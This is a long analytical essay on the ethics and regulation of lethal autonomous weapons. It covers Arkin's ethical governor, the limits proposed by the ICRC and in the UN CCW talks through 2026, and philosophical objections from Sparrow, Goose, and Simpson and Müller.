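Guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

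The 2 is for two dead civilians, each with a weight of 1. The 50 is for exceeding the permitted number of civilian casualties by one step, and the 25 is for exceeding the permitted damage to buildings. The total is high enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks a second target with Hellfires and again kills more civilians than expected, which brings guilt to the maximum of 100 and disables everything.

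The researchers chose these weights arbitrarily and did not recommend them for real missions, but the weights show that the adaptor mainly measures how wrong the robot was about the harm. That error accounts for most of the 57.75, and the deaths themselves account for very little. A single casualty on the robot's own side, however, has an infinite weight and disarms the robot at once. The same attack would score 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance, so a robot on a more important mission could make more mistakes before losing its weapons.

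The adaptor also depends on someone finding out about the harm. In the example, two of the deaths were counted only because soldiers were nearby to report them. If people died in a remote area or under a collapsed building, the robot might record no deaths and keep its bombs. Arkin and his co-authors argued that a mechanism that can only make the robot less destructive is better than none. This seems right, although the mechanism doesn't protect the first people the robot harms by mistake.

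### What the prototypes assumed

The group ran all these scenarios in MissionLab, its own program for planning and simulating robot missions, and no armed robot took part. In the funeral scenario, the simulation gave the governor the robot's correct identification of a group as enemy fighters and a map with the cemetery marked on it.

Arkin and colleagues acknowledged this assumption, writing that accurate identification with a reliable measure of uncertainty was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They still expected that better sensors and faster processing would eventually let robots outperform humans. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin also listed translating the law into a form that machines can use among the "daunting problems remaining".

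### Objections to encoding the laws of war

The simplest objection is that the governor depends on the accuracy of its inputs. In the case of the armed man on the path outside the village, it would need another program to establish whether he was a fighter or a herder. If that program was wrong, the governor could apply the rule about direct participation in hostilities perfectly and still approve an unlawful attack. Arkin's answer was the certainty threshold, below which the robot does not fire. This helps if the robot's estimate of its own certainty is reliable, but a herder identified as a fighter with 95 percent certainty would still pass the first step. Such mistakes may be more common in new surroundings, but the governor cannot correct them even in familiar ones.

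Critics also doubt that legal judgments can be turned into logical conditions at all. In an interview with the robotics site Robohub, Arkin said that the logic did not have to be deep because the rules were so explicit in many cases. He has a point about many rules of engagement, such as an order not to fire outside a kill box. But the cultural property rule shows how much a legal rule can change when it is translated into logic. The law protects certain property from attack, but generally not fighters standing near it, and an ordinary village cemetery may not qualify as cultural property. The program also needs a distance in metres for "near", which the law does not provide.

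The encoded rule here was stricter than the law, so its error protected the people at the funeral. Once fighters learned of the rule, it would also have given them a good reason to meet in cemeteries. Proportionality is harder to translate into a rule, because neither a strict version nor a loose one is obviously safe for a commander who also has soldiers to protect. The apparent precision of the prototype's table comes entirely from the judgment of whoever assigned the levels.

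Rules can also conflict, as Arkin acknowledged in his 2017 chapter. When an order to attack conflicts with a prohibition, the governor always follows the prohibition. Prohibitions on firing cannot conflict with one another, since a robot that holds its fire satisfies them all. This is one of the best features of the design, but it works less well when holding fire also leads to deaths, for example when gunmen in a hospital are shooting at the soldiers beside the robot. The law can allow an attack on a hospital that the enemy is misusing, usually after a warning, but under the prototype's rule hospitals could "in no circumstances" be attacked. Programmers could add the exception, but each exception would require the robot to make another judgment about the facts while under fire.

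Another objection is that the robot would show no mercy. Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, whereas the governor requires the robot to carry out any valid order. Arkin and his co-authors replied that a robot that strictly obeyed the laws of war would show compassion, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded. But the laws set only a minimum, so a robot that did no more than obey them would behave better than a soldier who commits a war crime and worse than one who lets a frightened teenager run away. The operator could still cancel the attack, but only if they were watching.

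Other critics argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for what such a robot did. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought it would be unjust to hold the commander responsible, and Andreas Matthias pointed out that the operator of a machine that learns may not be able to predict what it does. Arkin and colleagues answered Sparrow with the responsibility advisor, though they thought it naive to expect it to solve every case. In reply to Matthias, they ruled out neural networks and similar learning methods in the ethical components and allowed no learned changes during a mission, so the operator could read every rule in force. But the certainty figure for a target would today most likely come from a neural network, which the operator can't read in the same way. An operator who typed their name would therefore have accepted the rule against attacking civilians without knowing how the robot recognized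 a civilian.

No military appears to have fielded a weapon with an ethical governor, or at least none has announced doing so. When the work was fairly new, Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when the Pentagon intended to use the system, "if ever". Arkin told Robohub that his group had also developed an "intervening" version of the governor for health care.

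## The case for limits set by law and commanders

Armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades without an ethical governor. They decided where to put the weapon and when to switch it on, and the weapon attacked whatever matched its target profile. Some lawyers, engineers and governments think this division of labour is right. They think the restrictions should bind the people who use the weapon, and that the machine doesn't need any morality, even a bounded one.

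The US government stated the legal basis for this view in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a submission to the UN talks. It argued that a machine is not a moral agent that comes between a person's decision and its result, so people remain responsible when they use a weapon with autonomous functions. Arkin agreed that people were responsible but also wanted the robot to check each attack against the law. That check is much less necessary if a commander can choose surroundings in which nearly everything that fits the profile is a lawful target.

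### Choosing the place and the target

The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt defended this position in a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, which had argued that autonomous weapons could not comply with IHL. Schmitt pointed out that the law treats a weapon's design and its use separately. It bans a weapon as indiscriminate only if nobody could ever direct it at a lawful target or limit its effects as the law requires. Using a weapon that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians would be unlawful in most cities, but it might be lawful against tanks in a remote desert or warships on the open sea, away from civilians.

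The commander then has to know that the desert is empty. Herders and smugglers cross deserts, and fishing boats travel far from port, so someone has to check the area and have good reason to think it will stay clear until the weapon stops. Schmitt's argument also shows only that IHL does not already forbid every autonomous weapon, not that fielding one would reduce civilian deaths. A weapon confined to places without civilians cannot save the people whom frightened or vengeful soldiers kill elsewhere, and saving them was Arkin's main reason for wanting robots. His preference for interstate war has some of the same difficulty.

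In 2006 John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed limiting autonomous weapons by type of target. He suggested that machines should attack weapons and leave decisions about attacking people to human operators. He compared this to aiming at the bow or the arrow but not at the archer.

Canning's rule works well for a radar or an unattended missile launcher, which a sensor can recognize without inferring anyone's intentions. It is less convincing when someone is inside the weapon or holding it. A missile that hits a tank usually kills the crew, and a robot that shot at a rifle would probably kill or maim the person carrying it. The rule is also little help with the armed man on the path outside the village, because a herder's rifle can be the same model as an insurgent's. To protect the herder, the rule would have to allow attacks only on weapons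 that civilians do not own.

### Deciding before the attack

A commander who sets these limits makes the important decisions minutes or hours before the weapon selects a target, and people disagree about whether that counts as human control. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) that it can. They define meaningful human control as people making all the moral decisions, with machines allowed only to carry out those already made.

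Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from "realtime control", which they exercise as it arises. Planners have time to think but know less about what the weapon will meet, while operators can see the situation but may have only seconds to act. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and using realtime control for late changes to the plan.

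Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between carrying out a decision and making one, and they leave experts to judge where it lies. Three of their naval examples show the difficulty. A guided torpedo only carries out a decision the crew made at launch. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognizes the acoustic signature of a certain kind of ship, so people have described the target less precisely. The orders for an uncrewed boat that attacks any vessel it classifies as a threat leave still more room for interpretation.

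The Goalkeeper, a Dutch close-in gun that protects warships from missiles much as the Phalanx does, has very little to interpret, even in automatic mode. Its designers knew that the targets would be small, very fast and heading for the ship. The gun reaches only a few kilometres, and the crew can switch it off when the threat has passed. Because of these limits, it hardly matters that the gun has no understanding of the law.

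The gun's safety depends on the whole arrangement, including the crew. If they left it in automatic mode while friendly aircraft were landing nearby, the context would have changed without any change to the software. People who would limit autonomy to pre-specified contexts want other weapons to meet a similar standard, with the target, place and period settled before use. This is quite easy for an attack on a radar site but very hard for an attack on a town.

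Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a case from a US colonel who served in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building that may contain families. The soldiers can bombard the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw. No instruction written the day before could sensibly determine which option to choose, because the answer depends on who is inside and how much danger the soldiers are in. A commander who relied on prior control would have to keep autonomous weapons away from such buildings and leave the decision to people on the spot.

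### The Red Cross position

The ICRC also wants limits on users, but it does not want to leave all of them to commanders. In 2021 it recommended that states adopt new binding rules with two bans. One would cover autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The other would cover autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommended a combination of limits:

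- on targets, for example by allowing only objects that are military by nature
- on duration, area and scale, so that a person can exercise judgement and control over a specific attack
- on situations, for example by allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects

It also wanted people to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

The ICRC did not set a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. A single figure would probably be a poor guide, since ten minutes over a busy road can be riskier than a day over empty sea. The limits also depend on one another. A commander may reasonably give a weapon that can attack only warships a larger area than one that can attack any truck.

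The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, meaning those that react to a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

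Under that wording, all three missions Arkin recommended would be illegal. Clearing rooms, fighting snipers and guarding the Korean DMZ all involve attacks on people, and the proposal makes no exception for a robot that performs better than soldiers. An army could still use a robot if an operator approved each shot. Arkin and the ICRC both favour narrow use, but Arkin would let a machine make some of the decisions the ICRC most wants to reserve for people.

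The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, because other objects can stop being lawful targets before the weapon strikes. A civilian bus, for example, is a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. Tanks, missiles and warships don't change status so easily. This restriction would prevent many mistakes about what the target is, but it would not protect people near a lawful target. Limits on the situations and areas in which the weapons are used would have to do that.

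### The UN draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a minority can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted "elements of an instrument", which could later become a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

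The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) contained most of the limits on use that the ICRC wanted. It said that states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. Another clause limited operations to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". States were also to prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission, and to ensure that someone could deactivate it in time or that it could disable itself.

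The perimeter clause's purpose was "to minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians", which is close to Arkin's reason for avoiding counterinsurgency. To that end, the draft restricted each operation, whatever the kind of war. It did not ban targeting people, and most of its prohibitions restated IHL.

It also did not settle how early a person could exercise the required "judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegates whether people could exercise it before the weapon selected a target. Limits set in advance are the only control over a weapon that nobody supervises. If control always required someone to intervene during the attack, no use of a Harpy could comply, however small its search area.

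### What the adopted report kept

The draft had changed by July 2026. The ICRC complained that it no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature, and proposed restoring that restriction. The July text also had four measures for human control, down from five in the December text. The defined perimeter had been in the same clause as the restriction to military objects, so it was probably removed too, although a limit on geographical scope would have much the same effect.

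In den Bosch introduced another version on 3 September. He had removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that could not comply with IHL, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. He also said that one of the control measures essentially followed the group's 2023 report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains that this report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope.

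The next evening, he recorded that the group understood its definition to depend on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers built it for. In the United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. This distinction is close to the Pentagon's rule and leaves open the same question about formations that scatter.

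He then stopped the clock so the talks could run past their deadline. The group officially adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September, but delegates finished in the early hours of the next day. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability of the weapons. It also referred only to IHL, where earlier versions had covered international law in general.

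Human Rights Watch did not list the December limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements among the cuts, so they probably survived in some form. At a meeting the following week, in den Bosch said that the report specified how people exercise control and judgement, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on the same subject, and the public accounts do not show whether all four limits remain or how firmly they are worded.

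The restriction to military objects almost certainly did not survive, since it was missing in July and no delegation described its return. It is less clear whether the limit on a weapon changing its own mission parameters survived. On the last evening, Türkiye said that a paragraph in the draft did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person had authorized. A week later, France listed limits on such changes among the subjects missing from the report or in need of more work. Negotiators may have dropped the paragraph overnight, or France may have thought the remaining text was inadequate.

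Italy said that under the adopted text people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". This appears to resolve the chair's earlier question in favour of control in advance, so a commander could meet the requirement partly through decisions made before launch. Limits on time and place then matter more, because a commander who approves a launch over a wide area for a whole day decides very little about any particular attack.

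### The November conference

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the treaty, a majority of its members, but decisions required consensus.

The conference gave the expert group another two years to develop an instrument. Anews reported that the group will also make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

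Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity and urged them to respond to a General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The new mandate does require work on an instrument, but after two years the result could still be non-binding guidelines.

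### Existing law or new binding rules

In the September United Nations transcript, Russia's delegate said that IHL already applies fully to these weapons. He saw no convincing argument for extra preventive restrictions or prohibitions, and he thought the weapons could reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. Arkin made a similar claim about reducing harm, but he wanted evidence before deployment, and the Russian delegate offered none.

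The United States has concentrated on explaining how existing law applies. In March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. By September, it praised the adopted paragraphs on control and human judgement but still wanted more time to clarify the law and to discuss when states should review modified weapons. It also proposed that governments voluntarily exchange information on their practice. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States and Russia preferred national guidelines to binding international rules.

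A reasonable argument for this preference is that an attack that violates distinction or proportionality is already unlawful, and a new treaty would not make it more so. Detailed rules can also become outdated. The US delegation said that rapid technical change had made it hard to define autonomous weapons without including too much or too little, and the same problem could affect any list of permitted uses. India warned against stigmatizing new technologies or impeding legitimate research.

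Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules let each government decide what the rules require. Two armies could test how well the same machine recognizes surrendering soldiers, get the same error rate and reach opposite conclusions about whether its use was lawful. Austria warned that many national approaches and interpretations could undermine international law. The United States' own policy, Directive 3000.09, binds only the Pentagon, which can rewrite it. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published with two other organizations, an Amnesty International official also urged states to negotiate before the weapons became entrenched in military practice.

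A precise ban also forbids some uses that would do no harm. A robot sentry in an empty, fenced-off strip might never meet a civilian, and a future machine might recognize surrender better than a tired soldier does. Still, the case for a binding rule seems strongest for weapons that target people. Whether a person is a lawful target often depends on facts that no sensor can detect, and an army under pressure has strong reason to interpret a flexible standard in its own favor. When the targets are radars or warships, commanders can judge much more in advance, so limits on time and place may be enough, though campaigners would object to leaving even those limits to commanders' discretion.

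Limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce even under a treaty. Investigators looking at a crater may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target, and it would be just as hard to prove that an army had exceeded its time limit. A new protocol would also bind only the states that joined it, so Russia and the United States could let others agree on one and then stay out. A binding rule would mainly help with governments that want to comply. It would give their military lawyers a definite limit to apply when reviewing a weapon and a firm reason to refuse a commander who asked for more.

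### The two kinds of war in the texts

Neither the December draft nor the ICRC's proposals distinguish interstate war from counterinsurgency. The draft applies the same measures to international and non-international armed conflicts and says that IHL governs weapons in both. Workshops held alongside the September talks used scenarios from both types of conflict, according to the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The scenarios came from UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium* (2026), which notes that states have not agreed on any prohibited uses beyond the general provisions of international law.

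The ICRC's limits would still affect the two kinds of war very differently. They would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and never people. Insurgents generally have few such objects, so the weapons would have few targets in most counterinsurgencies. In an interstate war they would have many lawful targets, although they could not attack soldiers in a trench. The limits also handle awkward cases better than a rule based on the legal class of the conflict. They would have kept autonomous weapons from attacking people in occupied Baghdad, but would allow strikes on a column of rebel tanks in open desert.

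The adopted report apparently contains neither limit. A government using an autonomous weapon against insurgents would have to follow the general rules of IHL and any policy of its own.

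## The case against allowing autonomous weapons even in narrow settings

A policy that allows autonomous weapons to attack only tanks or radars protects civilians as long as the government follows it, but opponents doubt that governments would follow it for long. Many also think it is wrong for a machine to kill people even if it makes no mistakes. Campaigners often raise both objections together, but different evidence bears on them. If armies kept to narrow limits for fifty years, few people would still worry about the weapons spreading to new uses, but the moral objection would be as strong as before.

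### Why limits on use might fail

In a 2015 article printed opposite Arkin's in Communications of the ACM, Stephen Goose, then director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, argued that rules confining autonomous weapons to certain places or purposes would eventually fail, because countries would be tempted to use them in other ways "during the heat of battle or in dire circumstances". He thought that once the law accepted some uses, manufacturers would mass-produce the weapons and they would spread around the world.

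Suppose an army has drones that are permitted to attack only tanks. Enemy infantry break through its lines, and jamming has cut the radio links to its remotely piloted aircraft. The drones still work, and the army could easily be tempted to load a different target profile so they can attack the infantry. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) lists jamming, the speed of air combat and the cost of human operators among the pressures pushing armed forces towards autonomy. These pressures also exist outside empty deserts and other narrow settings where autonomous weapons might be allowed.

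Robots may also be harder to confine than older weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey pointed out in *Killing Made Easy* (2012) that a robot, unlike a missile, can carry several weapons into a war zone, and that its users don't have to decide beforehand how to use it there.

Defenders of autonomous weapons have suggested using them against isolated desert targets, under the sea, or to intercept rockets. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) replies with the precedent of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. People had defended these munitions by describing a lawful strike on a lone military target in an unpopulated desert, but armed forces went on to use them widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

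The cluster munitions precedent shows that an example of lawful use is very weak evidence of how armies will use a weapon. It is less useful for judging whether a binding limit would hold, because no treaty at the time confined cluster munitions to deserts, and armies had only the general rules of IHL to follow. The precedent is therefore a better argument against relying on those general rules, as Russia prefers, than against a treaty with specific limits on targets and areas.

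A desperate government might break a ban too. Goose would presumably answer that an army can't misuse weapons it doesn't have. This is right about cluster bombs, which an army has to manufacture and store. It is less convincing for autonomous weapons, because an army that obeyed a ban could still own remotely piloted drones, and the autonomous Reaper in Horowitz's example would differ from the piloted version only in its software. If the ban also covered development, as Goose wanted, that software would be missing or untested at the start of a war. This might delay its use by months or years, which could matter a great deal in a short war.

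Goose also expected a ban to stigmatize the weapons and so influence countries that never joined it. His best example of banning a weapon in advance was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. He said states had come to see that their armed forces would be better off if nobody had such lasers. Agreement may be harder to reach on autonomous weapons. According to another article in Communications of the ACM, they differ from most banned weapons because they have some uses that people consider acceptable or even obligatory, such as saving the lives of an army's own soldiers.

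In 2016 Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons, but it has since narrowed its demand. Its *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) calls for a treaty to prohibit those that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. The newer position assumes that some regulation can work, which Goose had doubted. It avoids part of his objection, since a ban on targeting people applies everywhere and doesn't depend on a commander staying inside a boundary. But control over the remaining weapons would still depend partly on limits of time and place, the kind he expected governments to break under pressure.

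Goose and Arkin held similar views on the burden of proof. Goose invoked the precautionary principle, under which anyone who wants to do something potentially harmful must first show that it is safe. Arkin's moratorium would impose much the same burden. They disagreed about the research that might meet it. Goose would have banned work on technology that was useful only for such weapons or explicitly intended for them, so few people could have gathered evidence that the weapons were safe.

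### What machines cannot judge

When Human Rights Watch (2012) announced *Losing Humanity*, its first report on autonomous weapons, it said they would lack the human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians. *Making the Case* explains that people often have to judge intentions to tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier, and that they do this using clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Goose considered compassion a further check on killing.

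Soldiers do not always act on what they notice. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood cites the 2006 survey that Arkin relied on, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent person. These answers weaken the claim about compassion, but they don't show that a machine could recognize a frightened civilian. Sharkey argued that robots would probably be more dangerous to civilians than soldiers are. Wood quotes his remark that the military robots under discussion were closer to a washing machine "than to a science fiction Terminator".

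Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who had questioned whether anyone could fairly take the blame for such robots, agreed with the critics that lawful use against insurgents or infantry in cities was unlikely for the foreseeable future. But he thought they had underestimated the case for narrow use. There are few civilian targets in anti-submarine warfare, and military systems are fairly easy to distinguish from civilian ones in air combat or in attacks on air defences. Tanks have distinctive shapes, heat and radar signatures. He wrote that the claim that machines will never reliably tell military from non-military targets in these settings "simply looks false", and that machines might even do better than people.

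Even in these settings, an autonomous weapon could still attack the wrong target. Sparrow mentions retired tanks in playgrounds and neutral warships passing through enemy waters. A damaged warship may no longer be a threat because it has lost its guns and needs its whole crew to keep it afloat, but its radar profile may not have changed. An officer might infer from the ship's behaviour that it was no longer a threat. Sparrow also considers whether forces could carry "surrender beacons", which would be more practical on ships and vehicles than on individual soldiers, but a crew might be too badly hurt to switch one on.

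Human Rights Watch objects to judging proportionality in advance, even by a careful commander. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander would have launched the attack in the circumstances at the time. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon hours before the attack has to rely on its programmers' predictions of how it will react to changes nobody foresaw. This objection is serious near a town, where a street can fill with people in minutes, but much weaker on the open sea, where the expected civilian harm may stay close to zero all day.

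### Whether fewer deaths would be enough

Sparrow thought that Arkin might be wrong to judge robots against how soldiers actually behave, even if the robots would kill fewer civilians. A soldier who deliberately or negligently killed two civilians for every ten enemy fighters could not defend himself by saying that others typically killed three. People expect soldiers never to kill civilians in this way, even though some do. Sparrow argued that unless the number of civilian deaths is all that matters, an army cannot justify sending a machine that it expects to break the rules.

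Sparrow gave a similar answer to the suggestion that civilians might prefer robots. One writer had argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to ground operations by the Pakistani army, which did more damage. Sparrow replied that such a choice is closer to coercion than consent, because the attacker has created both dangers.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that saving lives overall cannot justify wronging individuals, but still defend some autonomous weapons. They compare them to bridges, which must meet a "tolerance level", a required degree of reliability. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, people may die without anyone being to blame. They argue that the same could be true of a robot that killed civilians very rarely, as long as its use distributed risk fairly.

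They explain fairness with policies for protecting 20 million people, two of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Risk of death for each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

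Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is objectionable because it makes a million people less safe than they were with no intervention. Policy G makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think good autonomous weapons would resemble G, because the attacking army's soldiers would no longer be in danger and civilians on the other side would be safer than if human soldiers attacked.

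They therefore set two conditions. A force that includes robots must pose a lower risk of unjust death to civilians than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. An army could not use robots to protect its own soldiers if this put more civilians in danger.

This seems a better standard for accidents than perfection. Soldiers must never murder civilians, but armies may use artillery even though a shell occasionally lands in the wrong place. The harder problem is that an average can hide a policy like F. If a robot mistook armed herders for fighters more often than soldiers did, but made fewer mistakes about everyone else, total deaths could fall while the herders' risk rose. Simpson and Müller's own principle requires the policy to be justifiable to each person, so testers would have to measure the risk to the people a machine was most likely to misidentify.

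Their list of acceptable settings also expands rather quickly. They begin with air combat, space, the sea and nearly uninhabited land, then add robots that would attack pickup trucks with mounted guns in areas of Syria where Islamic State operated. Other armed groups in Syria used similar trucks. The expansion suggests how reasonable each extension can look, although a list made by two philosophers is not evidence of what armies would do.

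### Who would take the blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft bombing a column of soldiers who had clearly tried to surrender. He argued that its designers could not control what it had learned, its commander had not ordered the crime, and nobody could punish a machine. Simpson and Müller replied that adults who arm a child and send him into battle are responsible for what he does, however unpredictable he is. By the same reasoning, commanders and politicians would be responsible for sending out a robot they had good reason to think might commit such an attack. Simpson and Müller also wanted governments to license robots only after thorough testing, with officials sharing the blame if they failed to regulate the robots.

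Their reply identifies people who would deserve blame, but a court might be unable to hold them liable. Human Rights Watch points out that commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. A robot has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime for commanders to prevent or punish. If victims sued, the government and its contractors would often have immunity. These are strong objections to current law, though a government could answer many of them by accepting liability for every wrongful death its robots caused.

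Responsibility can also become unclear even when people still make the final decision. Arkin uses the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner as an example of people misreading evidence under pressure. In *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, Steele and Heinze instead blame the ship's targeting computer for misidentifying the airliner and the crew for trusting it over other evidence. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had recorded the aircraft's course and altitude correctly and that the crew had misread them, which favours Arkin's interpretation. Steele and Heinze may still be right that relying on a computer can make its operators feel less responsible.

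### Sparrow's argument from respect

Sparrow accepted that machines might become reliable in narrow settings, so he looked to the moral basis of distinction for another reason to oppose their use there.

He began with the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that people owe each other a kind of respect even in war. In Nagel's view, anything done intentionally to a person must be aimed at him "as a subject", and he should be able to recognize this. A soldier who shoots a machine-gunner is responding to a threat from that man. If the soldier killed the gunner's children to make him surrender, he would be treating them only as a way to pressure their father.

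Sparrow argued that distinction requires more than correctly sorting people into civilians and combatants. An attacker must recognize that the other person might have a right not to be attacked, and then consider whether something about him removes that protection. Sparrow drew here on Peter Asaro, an American philosopher who had argued for a ban in 2012. Even asking whether someone has such a right acknowledges his humanity. When a machine selects the target, according to Sparrow, there is in a sense nobody who decides whether that person should live or die, even if the machine never hits a civilian.

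Sparrow himself then questioned the argument's treatment of the robot as the killer. A machine that isn't a moral agent may be only a tool, as Arkin and others had said, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing. The officer doesn't know whom the robot will kill, but someone who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away usually doesn't know either. When soldiers lay a mine, it is still undetermined who will step on it. If these weapons allow a relation of respect between attacker and target, it is hard to see why a robot would not.

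In *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, a 2015 debate with Goose in Communications of the ACM, Arkin described autonomous weapons as, in effect, "mobile precision-guided munitions". Simpson and Müller similarly compared them to artillery, which kills large numbers of people the gunners never see. Few people now think firing a howitzer shows less respect than fighting face to face.

Not all of these comparisons favour robots. Sparrow noted that many people are uneasy about mines too, and most states have banned the anti-personnel kind, so an opponent could consistently reject both mines and autonomous weapons. The cruise missile is a harder case for opponents, though usually a person has chosen a particular building and has reasons for thinking it a lawful target. A robot searching an area leaves that choice to software. Some missiles already leave it to software to a degree. In 2007 Sparrow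 described the SLAM-ER, which could choose a target after reaching its area of operations.

Sparrow thought that the more an army praises a robot for making complex decisions by itself, the stranger it sounds to call the robot a mere tool. But he accepted that at least some planned weapons would have no agency, so he needed an argument against them that worked even if the officer was the killer.

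Sparrow based this objection on social convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime even though the dead cannot suffer, because it expresses contempt for them. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared social understandings, which can change. Sparrow thought that killing by robot currently expresses a similar contempt and treats people "like vermin". If an officer uses a robot to kill, the officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile it fires. Using it can therefore be disrespectful even if the missile is an ordinary Hellfire that would cause the same wounds if a helicopter crew fired it.

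His evidence for the convention was a University of Massachusetts survey of American public opinion. Goose (2015), in *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, reported that two-thirds of respondents who were aware of the issue opposed the weapons, with the strongest opposition from people with military ties. That opposition is substantial, but it does not show that respondents saw the weapons as disrespectful, since they may have opposed them because they expected malfunctions. A convention governing all armies would also need support from more than one country.

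Simpson and Müller had already answered an earlier, less developed version of this argument. They expected the horror to fade as robots became common, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. Sparrow conceded in a note that this could happen if the campaign for a ban failed, and that his argument from disrespect would then no longer hold. He suspected outrage was more likely to grow, because people would want to keep a distinction between themselves and machines.

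The concession is significant because this version of Sparrow's argument depends on what people currently regard as respectful. He therefore can't reply that getting used to something does not make it right, though that is true, and people have got used to some terrible practices in war. His original argument, in which the robot itself does the killing, would survive a change in public attitudes, but it requires a machine with more agency than many autonomous weapons are likely to have. Sparrow therefore has a reasonable case for a treaty now, but a much weaker case that the weapons would always be wrong.

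### Machines that attack only equipment

Sparrow did not discuss weapons that attack only unmanned equipment, and his argument gives little reason to ban them. If one drone rams another over open water, the attack disrespects no one because it has no human target. He also defined autonomous weapons to exclude automatic guns such as the Phalanx, whose behaviour is easier to explain.

But most military equipment has people in it. The settings in which Sparrow thought machines might be reliable involve tanks, warships and aircraft. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons aimed at people would still let an autonomous weapon attack a crewed tank, because the weapon's target profile would represent the vehicle. Under Sparrow's argument, the crew still have a claim to respect. His objection therefore applies in many of the settings where the practical objections are weakest.

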